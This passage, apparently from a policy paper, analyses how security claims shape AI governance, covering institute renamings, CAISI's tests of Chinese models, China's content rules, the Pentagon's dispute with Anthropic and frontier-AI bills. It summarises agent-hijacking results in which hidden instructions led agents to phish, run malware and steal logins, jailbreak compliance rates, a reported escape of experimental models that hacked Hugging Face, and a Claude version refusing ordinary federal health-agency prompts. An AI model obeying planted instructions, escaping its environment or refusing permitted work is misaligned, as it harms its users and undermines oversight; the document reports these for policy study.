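Conner argued that the steps together created a licensing system, though no single step did. The government now influenced the standard a model had to meet, who could use it early and when the public could have it. He accepted that another administration might also have acted against Mythos, and that the action may have been legitimate. Trump's opponents on the left were not the only ones to see a licensing system. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had already argued that Executive Order 14409 was setting up a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime",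 and cited the restrictions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 as confirmation.

The term "licensing" accurately describes Commerce's order against Anthropic, which formally required a licence. It is a looser fit for the GPT-5.6 launch, which OpenAI agreed to delay for about two weeks at the government's request. Nobody has shown what would have happened if OpenAI had refused, but it had just seen the government force a competitor's best models offline and had reason to expect consequences. The two cases show that the government can delay a release without a licensing law, but not that every developer now needs its approval.

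De Mooy thinks security review before release is reasonable in principle, and points to older export controls as a model for limiting it. The government published the encryption key lengths and computer performance levels that triggered those controls, while keeping its assessment methods classified. For AI, it could likewise publish the level of hacking ability that triggers review, and a deadline for the decision. Developers would then know in advance whether they needed to wait. If officials held back a model below the threshold, or let a rival's model above it go ahead, they would have to give a reason other than hacking ability.

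## Values and political aims in AI testing, procurement and content rules

Governments also invoke security when they decide what to test AI models for, what the models may say and which developers may sell to the state. These choices involve political values more directly than chip controls do. Officials have cited security both to remove such values from measures and to add them.

### Two testing institutes change their names

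Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to study the risks of advanced models. Meyer (2025) says it was mainly concerned with security risks, such as AI-assisted chemical or biological weapons and the loss of human control over a superintelligent system, and partly with social harms such as misinformation and bias. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. According to GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*, the government said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" and would gain a criminal misuse team. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) said the new name better reflected the institute's work on weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

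Fortune (2025) reported that the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, insisted it had focused on security from the start. He was right about most of the work. But the original remit included bias and the new one didn't, so in this respect the security label narrowed the institute's task. Research on loss of control continued after the change. Ten days after the renaming, in a statement published by Parallel Parliament (2025), a minister still warned of risks "from the models themselves" and called the institute critical to dealing with them.

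Narrowing a testing institute's remit to security also has drawbacks. A model that wrongly rejects benefit claims from one ethnic group harms people without threatening the state, so an institute devoted to security has little reason to look for it. The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quotes this kind of objection from the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. An equality regulator might be better at testing for such bias, but only if it has staff who can test models.

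The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to develop standards for the safety, security and testing of models and for authenticating AI-generated content. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained in the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security".

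Lutnick was thus accusing his predecessors of expanding a security justification. He gave no example, and the charge fits the old institute poorly because it had no power to regulate anyone. He narrowed the centre's safety work by telling it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyber-attacks and biological and chemical weapons. But he also told it to assess foreign competition, look for malign foreign influence in adversaries' models, resist burdensome foreign regulation of American technology and help ensure American dominance of international AI standards. Resisting foreign regulation doesn't protect anyone from a dangerous model. These tasks expanded the centre's aims beyond the 2023 remit, though Lutnick announced the change openly.

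### What the American centre tested in Chinese models

By July 2025 the State and Commerce Departments were already putting standard questions to Chinese models, in Chinese and English, to see how closely the answers followed Beijing's line, according to Pakistan Today's *U.S. agencies evaluate censorship in Chinese language models* (2025). Later that month President Trump's AI Action Plan told CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points. The centre's published evaluations combined these political tests with tests of security, and then left the political ones out:

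| Published | Model | Security and safeguards | Agreement with Chinese government narratives |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | R1-0528 agents 12 times as likely as US models to obey hidden malicious instructions; R1-0528 complied with 94% of malicious requests when jailbroken, against 8% for US models | Four times as many misleading narratives as US models |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Hacking ability only | About 26% of talking points in Chinese, 7% in English |
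| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking ability only | No result |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Resisted all public hijacking attacks; refused none of 10 tasks in developing cyber-attacks | No result |

The first security test covered agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that, in a simulated workplace, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. Vulnerability to hijacking is a security flaw by any ordinary definition, because it lets an outsider use the agent against its user.

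Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that the centre used 190 questions for the political test. The underlying rates are lower than the fourfold difference may suggest. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that, in one set of results, DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with misleading narratives in 5 per cent of its English answers and 12 per cent of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for American models. The centre used a larger set of questions for Kimi K2 Thinking, so it cautions against comparing that model's scores directly with DeepSeek's.

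There is a reasonable case for counting this as security. Chinese developers must filter political content by law, and their models are spreading abroad. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found them in use across the American economy and warned that ordinary evaluations may not detect differences in how they behave. An intelligence analyst who uses one of these models to summarise Chinese news could miss something important about Taiwan. Political censorship may also affect work unrelated to politics. The security company CrowdStrike reported in 2025 that DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when a request mentioned topics Beijing considers sensitive.

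A developer's nationality is an imperfect guide to whether a model is biased towards the Chinese state, because American models share some of this bias. Fortune (2026) describes a study that put the same political questions to models in Chinese and English. Raters found Claude Sonnet's Chinese answer more favourable to China's leaders and institutions than its English answer 68.8 per cent of the time. According to The Gold Report's *The Surprising Way China's Censorship Is Shaping American AI*, researchers attribute this to the large share of state media in Chinese-language text online. The figure compares pairs of answers and doesn't measure how often they are false, so it doesn't show that Claude is as censored as DeepSeek.

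Chinese models also differ among themselves. Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, tested hundreds of sensitive questions and found mixed results. GLM-5.3 Flash, for instance, answered plainly that China violates human rights. When companies build on a Chinese model, their versions may not inherit its politics. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reports on research that compared Chinese models with smaller models trained from them, using 152 pairs of prompts in which one prompt of each pair was about China.

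Treating political answers as a security risk is also open to an objection of principle, because propaganda works only on people who accept it, whereas a hijacked agent can hand over a password whatever the user believes. To score these answers, officials also have to decide which narratives are misleading, which is awkward for an administration that had just accused its predecessors of censorship. The political test is best treated as a security test when it concerns government use or a hidden effect on other tasks. When it measures what a chatbot tells an ordinary user about Chinese history, it is closer to consumer information, and may be worth publishing as such.

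From June 2025 the centre's remit included foreign influence, so the tests fell within it. But Lutnick cited the DeepSeek results in declaring that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous, which sounds more like sales promotion than a warning. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggested that a political agenda might lie behind the later finding that Chinese models were falling further behind, citing an independent index that showed a steady gap. The evaluations look more even-handed than the publicity. CAISI (2026) chose its benchmarks for DeepSeek V4 Pro in advance and reported that the model was cheaper than a comparable American one on five of seven tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model may be harder to hijack than other Chinese open models.

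Politicians can also exert influence by holding back test results. A former State Department official wrote in Just Security that the centre had tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that indecision among Commerce's leaders held up the results for months. In August 2026 Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, complained that the centre had stopped publishing its findings on Chinese propaganda, and asked whether it would test for propaganda in future. Two of the centre's leaders had also left within four months. Politicians in both parties are therefore pressing for Beijing's narratives to be treated as a security matter, but the centre still narrowed what it published.

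### Socialist values and "woke" models

China's rules openly combine security with political values. The Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require developers to uphold the "core socialist values". The Communist Party adopted these twelve values in 2012, and they include patriotism, harmony and the Party's versions of democracy and freedom. The rules ban content that incites subversion or separatism, along with discrimination and obscenity. Anyone offering a public service that could shape opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithms. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research group, notes that the 2015 National Security Law and the 2017 Cybersecurity Law reinforce the duty to filter content.

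A technical standard of February 2024, TC260-003, explains how developers should check their systems. It lists 31 risks, in five groups:

- violations of the core socialist values
- discrimination
- commercial offences such as stealing trade secrets
- infringements of personal rights, including privacy
- inaccuracy or unreliability in sensitive uses such as medicine

Developers must sample each source of training data and reject it if more than 5 per cent of the content is illegal or harmful. They then test the model with a bank of at least 2,000 questions, and at least 90 per cent of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions in a separate bank that it should not answer. It may refuse no more than 5 per cent of another set that it should answer, including questions about China's political system and history, so a developer cannot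 comply by making it refuse every sensitive question. A national standard based on this document took effect in November 2025.

This breadth is original, because China's National Security Law makes cultivating the core socialist values one of the state's security tasks. A political filter therefore serves the law's stated aim. People who object to the filter are objecting to that aim, and it would be wrong to describe the filter as a safety rule that expanded beyond its original purpose. Combining political and safety requirements does make the assessment hard for outsiders to interpret. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and a model that passes may be good at protecting privacy, good at avoiding criticism of the Party, or both. *Chinese AI Models Face Global Trust Deficit Due to Censorship* (2026), a news agency report, says that DeepSeek R1 refused about 85 per cent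 of politically sensitive prompts and describes the political requirement as a "stability tax" on Chinese developers.

The United States has its own official test of political content, but the stated reasons for the main measure are accuracy and reliability, not security. Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, directs agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". It singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that distorts answers. Its operative rules mention national security only to let officials exempt models used in national security systems.

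Because the order doesn't rest on a security claim, critics don't have to dispute a threat before arguing that "neutrality" is a strange name for a rule that names one side's ideology. The order is also narrower than the Chinese rules, because it governs what the government buys and says officials should be hesitant to regulate private models. It may still affect other customers if developers find it too expensive to train a separate model for the government. The Federal Trade Commission has since considered making companies disclose political bias built into their models. According to The Gold Report, the proposal relies on a consumer protection law against deceptive practices, so it doesn't need a security claim either.

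### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

A procurement dispute in 2026 did concern security. The Pentagon had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the company. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon asked that autumn for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

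Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough to select and kill people without human control, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. It offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Defence officials replied that the armed forces, not a contractor, decide which lawful operations to conduct. Thayer (2026) defends their position on practical grounds in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that if a supplier reserves control over lawful uses of an essential tool, commanders can't be certain it will work when they need it.

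On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. Otherwise he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to comply. When Anthropic refused, Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. The formal designation followed on 3 March under two statutes.

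Congress passed the first statute, now section 3252 of title 10, because it feared attacks on defence systems through a globalised technology industry. The section defines supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Instructions from 2012 gave foreign intelligence services and terrorists as examples. Before excluding a supplier, the secretary must find that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, refers much more broadly to the risk that "any person" may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product.

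On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The government had abandoned its main technical argument, that Anthropic might have a back door into deployed models, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Officials had also acted as though they did not fear sabotage. Hegseth had considered declaring the company essential to national security, and on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, the Pentagon's negotiator wrote to Anthropic that "we are very close here". Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair procedure and misused section 3252. She added that the Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

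The appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the 2018 act. It refused to suspend the designation in April, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) records, and upheld the designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the military considered necessary. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, because the 2018 act did not require a bad motive on Anthropic's part. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals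 court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

The majority's fear has some basis. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a federal health agency, until Anthropic helped fix the problem. But the Pentagon used a different version and tested each new model before deploying it, and Anthropic could not alter a model once it was running on military systems. A hidden refusal would therefore have to go undetected in those tests. The two restrictions in dispute were stated openly in the contract.

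The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work, but does not bar Anthropic from working with the rest of the government. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. A week later, 17 former national security officials supported the request. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they pointed out that Hegseth had announced the designation four days before making the formal determination, and called this "the hallmark of pretext". On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear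 the case, because it has reversed three major rulings in the executive's favour since 2018.

The answer to the fifth step of the test depends on the part of the government's action. The Pentagon could have stopped buying Claude over the contract terms, without mentioning security. It needed the security label to exclude Claude from its contractors' defence work. The 2018 act may be broad enough to allow that exclusion, which would make it a case of original breadth. The announced ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic had no basis in section 3252 and no plausible connection to sabotage. The evidence of pretext for this ban is unusually strong, because the officials had stated their anger in public and the lawsuit brought out their emails.

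### Whether security claims lower safety standards

Security claims may also weaken safety measures. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that AI companies and some AI safety organisations have used the race with China and speculative fears of extinction to justify lower standards for military AI.

Khlaaf and Myers West start with risk thresholds, the levels of danger a society will accept from a technology. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Starr thought that in a democracy engineers should estimate such risks, and that the public and its representatives should decide which to accept. Nobody has made that decision for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West say that developers have set their own standards instead, and have borrowed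 terms from safety engineering while changing their meaning. A "safety case", for example, is traditionally an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Some AI companies apply the term to general claims, such as that a model will not cause a large-scale catastrophe.

One of their yardsticks shows how far AI safeguards are from older standards. Engineers grade safety functions by how often they fail when needed. The lowest grade allows failure in 1 to 10 per cent of cases, and the highest in no more than 0.01 per cent. In CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation, the American models complied with 8 per cent of malicious requests under a common jailbreak. If refusing such requests is the safety function, those models would barely earn the lowest grade, and their failure rate would be

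8% / 0.01% = 800

times the limit for the highest. The comparison is rough, because engineers devised the grades for equipment that fails by chance and an attacker picks the requests most likely to work. Still, few people would accept an 8 per cent failure rate in a weapon's safety catch.

To show that a security claim reduced safety, however, a critic needs evidence that officials dropped or weakened an earlier requirement for that reason, not just that the current standard is low. Khlaaf and Myers West point to Task Force Lima, a Pentagon group that was supposed to create a framework for evaluating AI models. It chose general capability tests over established military methods, and was replaced by a unit for rapid experimentation. This suggests that standards were weakened, but they acknowledge that few details of the unit's testing are available. The AI Now Institute (2025), where both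 work, raised similar concerns about the British institute's partnership with a Ministry of Defence laboratory. Dropping bias from the British institute's remit removed a subject of research without changing how safe a military system had to be.

Better evidence came after the paper appeared. In January 2026, Hegseth issued a memo ordering officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services. One section of the memo is titled "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". The clause removes restrictions that a developer may have imposed because its model is unreliable. The government's own testing rules could still prevent an unsafe use, so the memo weakened one protection and left the rest to the Pentagon.

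The same dispute also counts against Khlaaf and Myers West's description of "AI safety" proponents as promoters of military adoption, since Anthropic, a company known for AI safety, risked its defence business over two restrictions. It is an imperfect counterexample because it had already agreed to uses such as offensive cyber operations. Later events have also undermined the paper's dismissal of dangerous capabilities as speculative. By July 2026 CAISI was scoring models on their ability to exploit real vulnerabilities in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, and a month earlier Commerce had restricted two models over hacking. General capability tests are useful for finding out what an attacker could do with a model, but Khlaaf and Myers West are right that these tests can't show whether a model is safe to use for choosing targets.

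Their prediction may still come true through the courts. The appeals judges treated Claude's built-in restrictions as support for calling Anthropic a security risk, and the 17 former officials warned that other developers would hesitate to build safeguards the Pentagon might dislike. Hegseth had told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised the same concerns. Comparing the restrictions in defence contracts signed before and after the ruling would show whether developers have become more compliant, but the public rarely sees those contracts.

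## Conditions under which AI safety measures take on other aims

Seven conditions might explain why some security measures took on new aims while others kept their original aim or shrank. A law may define the threat vaguely, give officials wide discretion or let them act in secret. Courts and legislators may review its use only weakly. Officials may find an old power easy to reuse, as in the cost model, and may have little prospect of getting a new law. An organised group may also profit from the wider use.

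The table compares eleven measures on these conditions. "Widened" means that a measure gained new aims or new reach. Each entry is a judgement about the period in which the measure changed. A year shows when a reform removed or greatly weakened a condition.

| Measure | Outcome | Vague threat | Wide discretion | Secrecy | Weak review | Cheap reuse | Organised beneficiaries | Blocked legislation |
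|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 232 tariffs | Widened | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| IEEPA tariffs | Widened, then struck down | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Unclear |
| Investment review | Widened | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No |
| Chip controls in 2025 | Widened | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| June 2026 order on Anthropic's models | Widened, then withdrawn | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Partly |
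| Supply-chain designation | Widened | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
| Encryption controls | Narrowed | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Unclear |
| FBI searches under Section 702 | Narrowed | Yes | Until 2024 | Yes | Until 2024 | Until 2024 | No | No |
| British council surveillance | Narrowed | Until 2012 | Until 2012 | Yes | Until 2012 | Until 2012 | No | No |
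| Landsbanki freeze | Held | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Partly | No |
| Delayed-notice warrants | Aim held, use grew | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Yes |

Weak review best distinguishes the measures that widened from the others. Every measure that widened had weak review at least in part. Reforms strengthened review of FBI searches and council surveillance, and the Landsbanki freeze needed approval from both Houses of Parliament from the start. The comparison overstates the importance of this condition, though, because legislators narrowed two of the measures by adding review. The entry for delayed-notice warrants is also debatable, since a judge has to approve each one but almost never refuses.

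The presence of organised beneficiaries distinguishes less clearly between measures that widened and those that did not. Such beneficiaries are obvious only for Section 232 and the chip sales, both of which widened. In the encryption case, the organised industry opposed the control because it cost them money, and that opposition probably mattered more than the lack of anyone profiting from the control.

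Vague definitions, wide discretion and easy reuse are found both in measures that expanded and in measures that didn't. They make expansion possible without making it likely. Secrecy doesn't distinguish the two groups either, because the tariffs widened publicly while FBI searches fell within a largely secret programme. It is hard to judge whether blocked legislation contributes to expansion, since officials who reuse an old power rarely ask for a new one first. The delayed-notice warrants met several of the conditions but kept their original aim, because the legal text already covered every federal crime and left little room for expansion.

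These eleven cases do not test which conditions cause a measure to take on other aims. Seven yes-or-no conditions allow 2⁷ = 128 combinations, and eleven cases can cover at most eleven of them. Nine of the cases are American, and all eleven attracted attention because somebody objected.

### Why AI measures are more exposed

A frontier model can tutor a student, write software or help plan a cyber-attack, so a rule about the model affects all of these uses, and officials who control its release gain some influence over each. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose regulating large developers rather than particular models or uses. Legislators would then not need to define a dangerous model. But the rule's targets would also be easy to list by name, which would help an official who wanted to reward or punish one of them.

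The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a July bill, reserves some of its duties for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Few developers would meet both thresholds. Companies of that size can also help to write the rules. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than FRONTIER and thought it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder.

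Thresholds also go out of date quickly. Several American proposals define a frontier model by the computing power used in training, usually 10²⁶ operations, and the European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵. De Mooy points out that developers can keep their training below such a threshold, that better algorithms make it less useful, and that later training that takes little computing power can change what a model does without crossing it. Regulators therefore have to keep revising the rule. Each revision may be a sensible response to a changed threat, but it is also a chance to add another goal, and outsiders will find it hard to tell the two apart.

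They will find it harder still when the evidence is secret. Developers hold most of the test results, and Executive Order 14409 classified the process for deciding which models the government reviews. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, objected that most lab staff have no security clearance, so researchers would not know whether the order covered the model they were training. Zvi's *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases* also quotes Ball's guess that officials were hiding their failure to agree on a better threshold than 10²⁶.

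### Three arguments about security and discretion

*A Warning for Frontier AI Model Governance* (Fidler and Kristoffersen, 2026) argues that the word "cybersecurity" can replace reasoning about hard policy choices. Mailyn Fidler has made the broader case in a law review article on what she calls cybersecuritisation. According to its abstract, reproduced in *Cybersecurity Mission Creep in the US* (Schneier, 2026), policymakers have recast misinformation, children's use of social media and even antitrust rules as cybersecurity problems. Fidler argues that this makes important issues seem urgent and exceptional, and that legislators then simplify them and defer to specialists whose choices are hard for the public to follow.

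According to a reader of Schneier's blog, an audience member at one of Fidler's talks objected that experts had spent 10 or 15 years telling people that cybersecurity was everywhere, including in thermostats and water treatment plants. Fidler replied that this might be true, but that cybersecurity was not in children's social lives. The objection is stronger for frontier models. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that experimental models had left their test environment and hacked into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. "Cybersecurity" is the right word for a danger like that. But using the word does not settle who should be able to shut a model down, for how long, or how much harm to its users is acceptable. Fidler and Kristoffersen want legislators to argue about these choices.

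In June the legal scholar Heath argued in Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* that the executive order amounts to rule by discretion. The order doesn't define the "trusted partners" who get early access to a model or limit how long the early period can last, so the government and the developer could in principle restrict a model to a small group indefinitely. Heath thinks the leading companies would gain from this, because government approval protects their position against smaller rivals. The law firm A&O Shearman was already advising companies to approach agencies early to improve their chances of becoming trusted partners.

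So far, events support only part of this. Developers have reason to treat the voluntary scheme as compulsory, but Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 both reached the general public within weeks. Heath himself acknowledged that the order might have no effect.

In *Locked Down*, the policy writer Leicht dislikes the concentration of power as much as Heath does, but thinks the danger is real enough that governments will take control anyway. He describes officials as reacting to one alarming incident after another without a grand design, and believes that arguments from principle will lose. He would rather spread the power by giving some of it to civilian agencies, Congress and outside evaluators. He particularly wants to avoid leaving AI policy solely to intelligence agencies, which can classify the relevant information and then argue that only they have the expertise to act on it.

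De Mooy's proposal concentrates on procedure. Each review would end in one of a few fixed outcomes, with written reasons. If a review passed its deadline, the developer could release the model unless the government invoked a specific legal power to stop it. Developers could appeal to another authority, and the public would get yearly figures on how many models officials had reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. She also wants published criteria for early access, because about 100 organisations had it by August and outsiders did not know why.

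She wants developers to be able to predict, before training finishes, whether officials will review a model. This is difficult because she also wants the decision to depend on dangerous abilities, which nobody can measure reliably until the model exists. She proposes using computing power as a first screen and testing abilities afterwards. Developers would then know that a review is possible, but not how it will end. Releasing a model by default when testers run out of time is also risky if a serious problem remains unresolved, though the rule gives officials a reason to finish reviews on time.

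Some people who dislike regulation also support a formal process. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) opposes having an agency approve models the way one licenses medicines. He still considers the informal system worse in some respects, because a licensing agency would at least have to give reasons that companies could challenge.

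### Which safeguards have worked

An expiry date is a crude way to enforce Floyd's rule that exceptional measures should end with the threat. In 2001 Congress set 16 of the USA PATRIOT Act's surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005, but not section 213, which covers delayed notice. As the date approached, Congress briefly extended the 16 provisions, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent.

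Section 215, one of the two that kept an expiry date, let investigators obtain business records. The government used it secretly to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, and Congress renewed it several times while many members did not know of this use, which the Snowden leaks then revealed. The section lapsed on 1 June 2015, and Congress restored it a day later with a ban on bulk collection. It lapsed again in March 2020, when Congress and the president could not agree on a renewal. The expiry date thus became an effective check only once the bulk collection was public. Congress also passed the 2024 limits on FBI searches when Section 702 was about to expire.

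Other renewal requirements have done less to limit powers. Britain's Parliament had to renew the 2001 power to detain foreign terrorist suspects, did so in 2003 and 2004, and gave it up only after the country's highest court ruled against it. American national emergencies end after a year unless the president renews them, and presidents have kept renewing the one concerning Iran since 1979. When the Export Administration Act lapsed in 2001, the president continued its export controls under emergency powers with fewer limits. Renewal works as a check when whoever decides on it does not use the power themselves and knows how officials have used it.

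An expiry date can also endanger a measure that most people want to keep. A 2015 US law lets companies share information about cyber threats without risking antitrust liability. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that political objections to the federal cybersecurity agency had helped delay the law's long-term renewal.

Limits on a measure's purpose have some effect if a court or supervisor enforces them. Judge Lin relied on the word "adversary" when she ruled for Anthropic under one procurement statute, but the Pentagon had a second statute without that word. The FBI's ban on most searches for evidence of crime was introduced together with a requirement for advance approval, so the ban's effect is hard to isolate.

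Publishing the criteria helped in the encryption case because researchers could show publicly that keys of the permitted length no longer protected anything. Nobody outside government could test a classified AI threshold in this way. If officials licensed the publication of model weights, constitutional law might provide another check. Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any such licensing should include free speech protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech.

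Reporting duties seem weak on their own. The use of delayed-notice warrants kept rising for years despite yearly reports, and FBI searches probably fell more because of the approval rules than because of publication. Independent advice can fail in the same way, as it did over Part 2 of the 2001 Act. Reviewers seem to need the power to block what they review. Magistrates gained that power over surveillance by councils, but only after the surveillance had begun to fall.

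### The cost of tight limits

Each of these safeguards could also block a justified response. A legislature that defines the threat as hacking may leave officials without the power to act when the next model can design a pathogen. Leicht expects the danger to spread from hacking to biology as developers apply the methods they refined on software. King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, praises FRONTIER for leaving technical standards out of the statute, so that the people assessing developers can change their methods as models change.

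FRONTIER's July text shows what can go wrong when a limit moves in only one direction. The regulator may raise the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but not lower it. This prevents officials from gradually extending the law to smaller models. But suppose, purely for illustration, that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given ability every year. After three years, a model as capable as one on today's threshold would need

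10²⁶ / 2³ = 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations

and would fall outside the law, however dangerous it was. Congress could let the regulator lower the threshold for a fixed period, with published evidence, and require a vote to keep the change. That would give a new threat some cover while making a permanent extension a matter for legislators.

### The bills before Congress

By early December 2026, Congress had several bills on frontier AI before it and had passed none. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three that would create a new regulator within the Commerce Department. A fourth would give the Department of Homeland Security a shutdown power.

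| Bill | Status | Who decides | Main power |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced in July | Homeland security secretary | Order a developer to limit or shut down a system |
| FRONTIER Act | July bill in committee; revised version since | Commerce, with licensed private verifiers | Block dangerous models, without binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | New Senate bill | Commerce, with private verifiers | Approve advanced models before release |
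| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Commerce, with government evaluators inside companies | Set safety standards, block releases and limit growth in capabilities |

The Kill Switch Act came days after the Hugging Face incident. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) reports that defying an emergency order could bring fines of up to $20 million a day. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told the magazine that the government was very unlikely to use such a law quickly enough to stop an intrusion, and far more likely to misuse it. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026) finds that such proposals leave unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would cover and when it would happen. A power to act within hours has to leave officials some discretion, but Congress could require the secretary to publish reasons and go to a judge within days.

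FRONTIER's July text defines the threat it addresses far more precisely than most of the older laws did. A catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve listed conduct, such as help with a biological weapon or a model evading control. Rules must go through public notice and comment, and the regulator must review the thresholds every two years and publish its reasoning.

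Two of the bill's other definitions are looser. The commerce secretary could suspend a model's development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). But the bill defines that phrase as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk. Read literally, this means the risk has to be present, but the disaster can be years away. Under the bill, safety measures are also adequate when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill does not exclude commercial or strategic advantage from those benefits, so a future official could lawfully weigh competition with China against safety.

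The regulator looks fragile. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that a single line in the definitions creates the post, despite its long list of duties. The commerce secretary fills the post. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* adds that the July bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. An employee may be the first person not involved in an agency's reasoning to notice that an assessment has started to serve another goal.

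MONITOR would turn the government's informal influence over releases into a licensing system. That could be an improvement by Londoño's reasoning, provided the statute defines the criteria for approval and lets developers appeal. But the government would be at least as tempted to trade a licence to release a model worth billions as it was to trade the chip licences of 2025. A ban on attaching payments or unrelated conditions to licences would help, though a similar ban did not prevent the chip deals.

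SAFE AI goes furthest, because it would let CAISI, which already works on foreign competition, limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities. CAISI could then ease a limit because a rival country was catching up and still describe the decision as a security measure.

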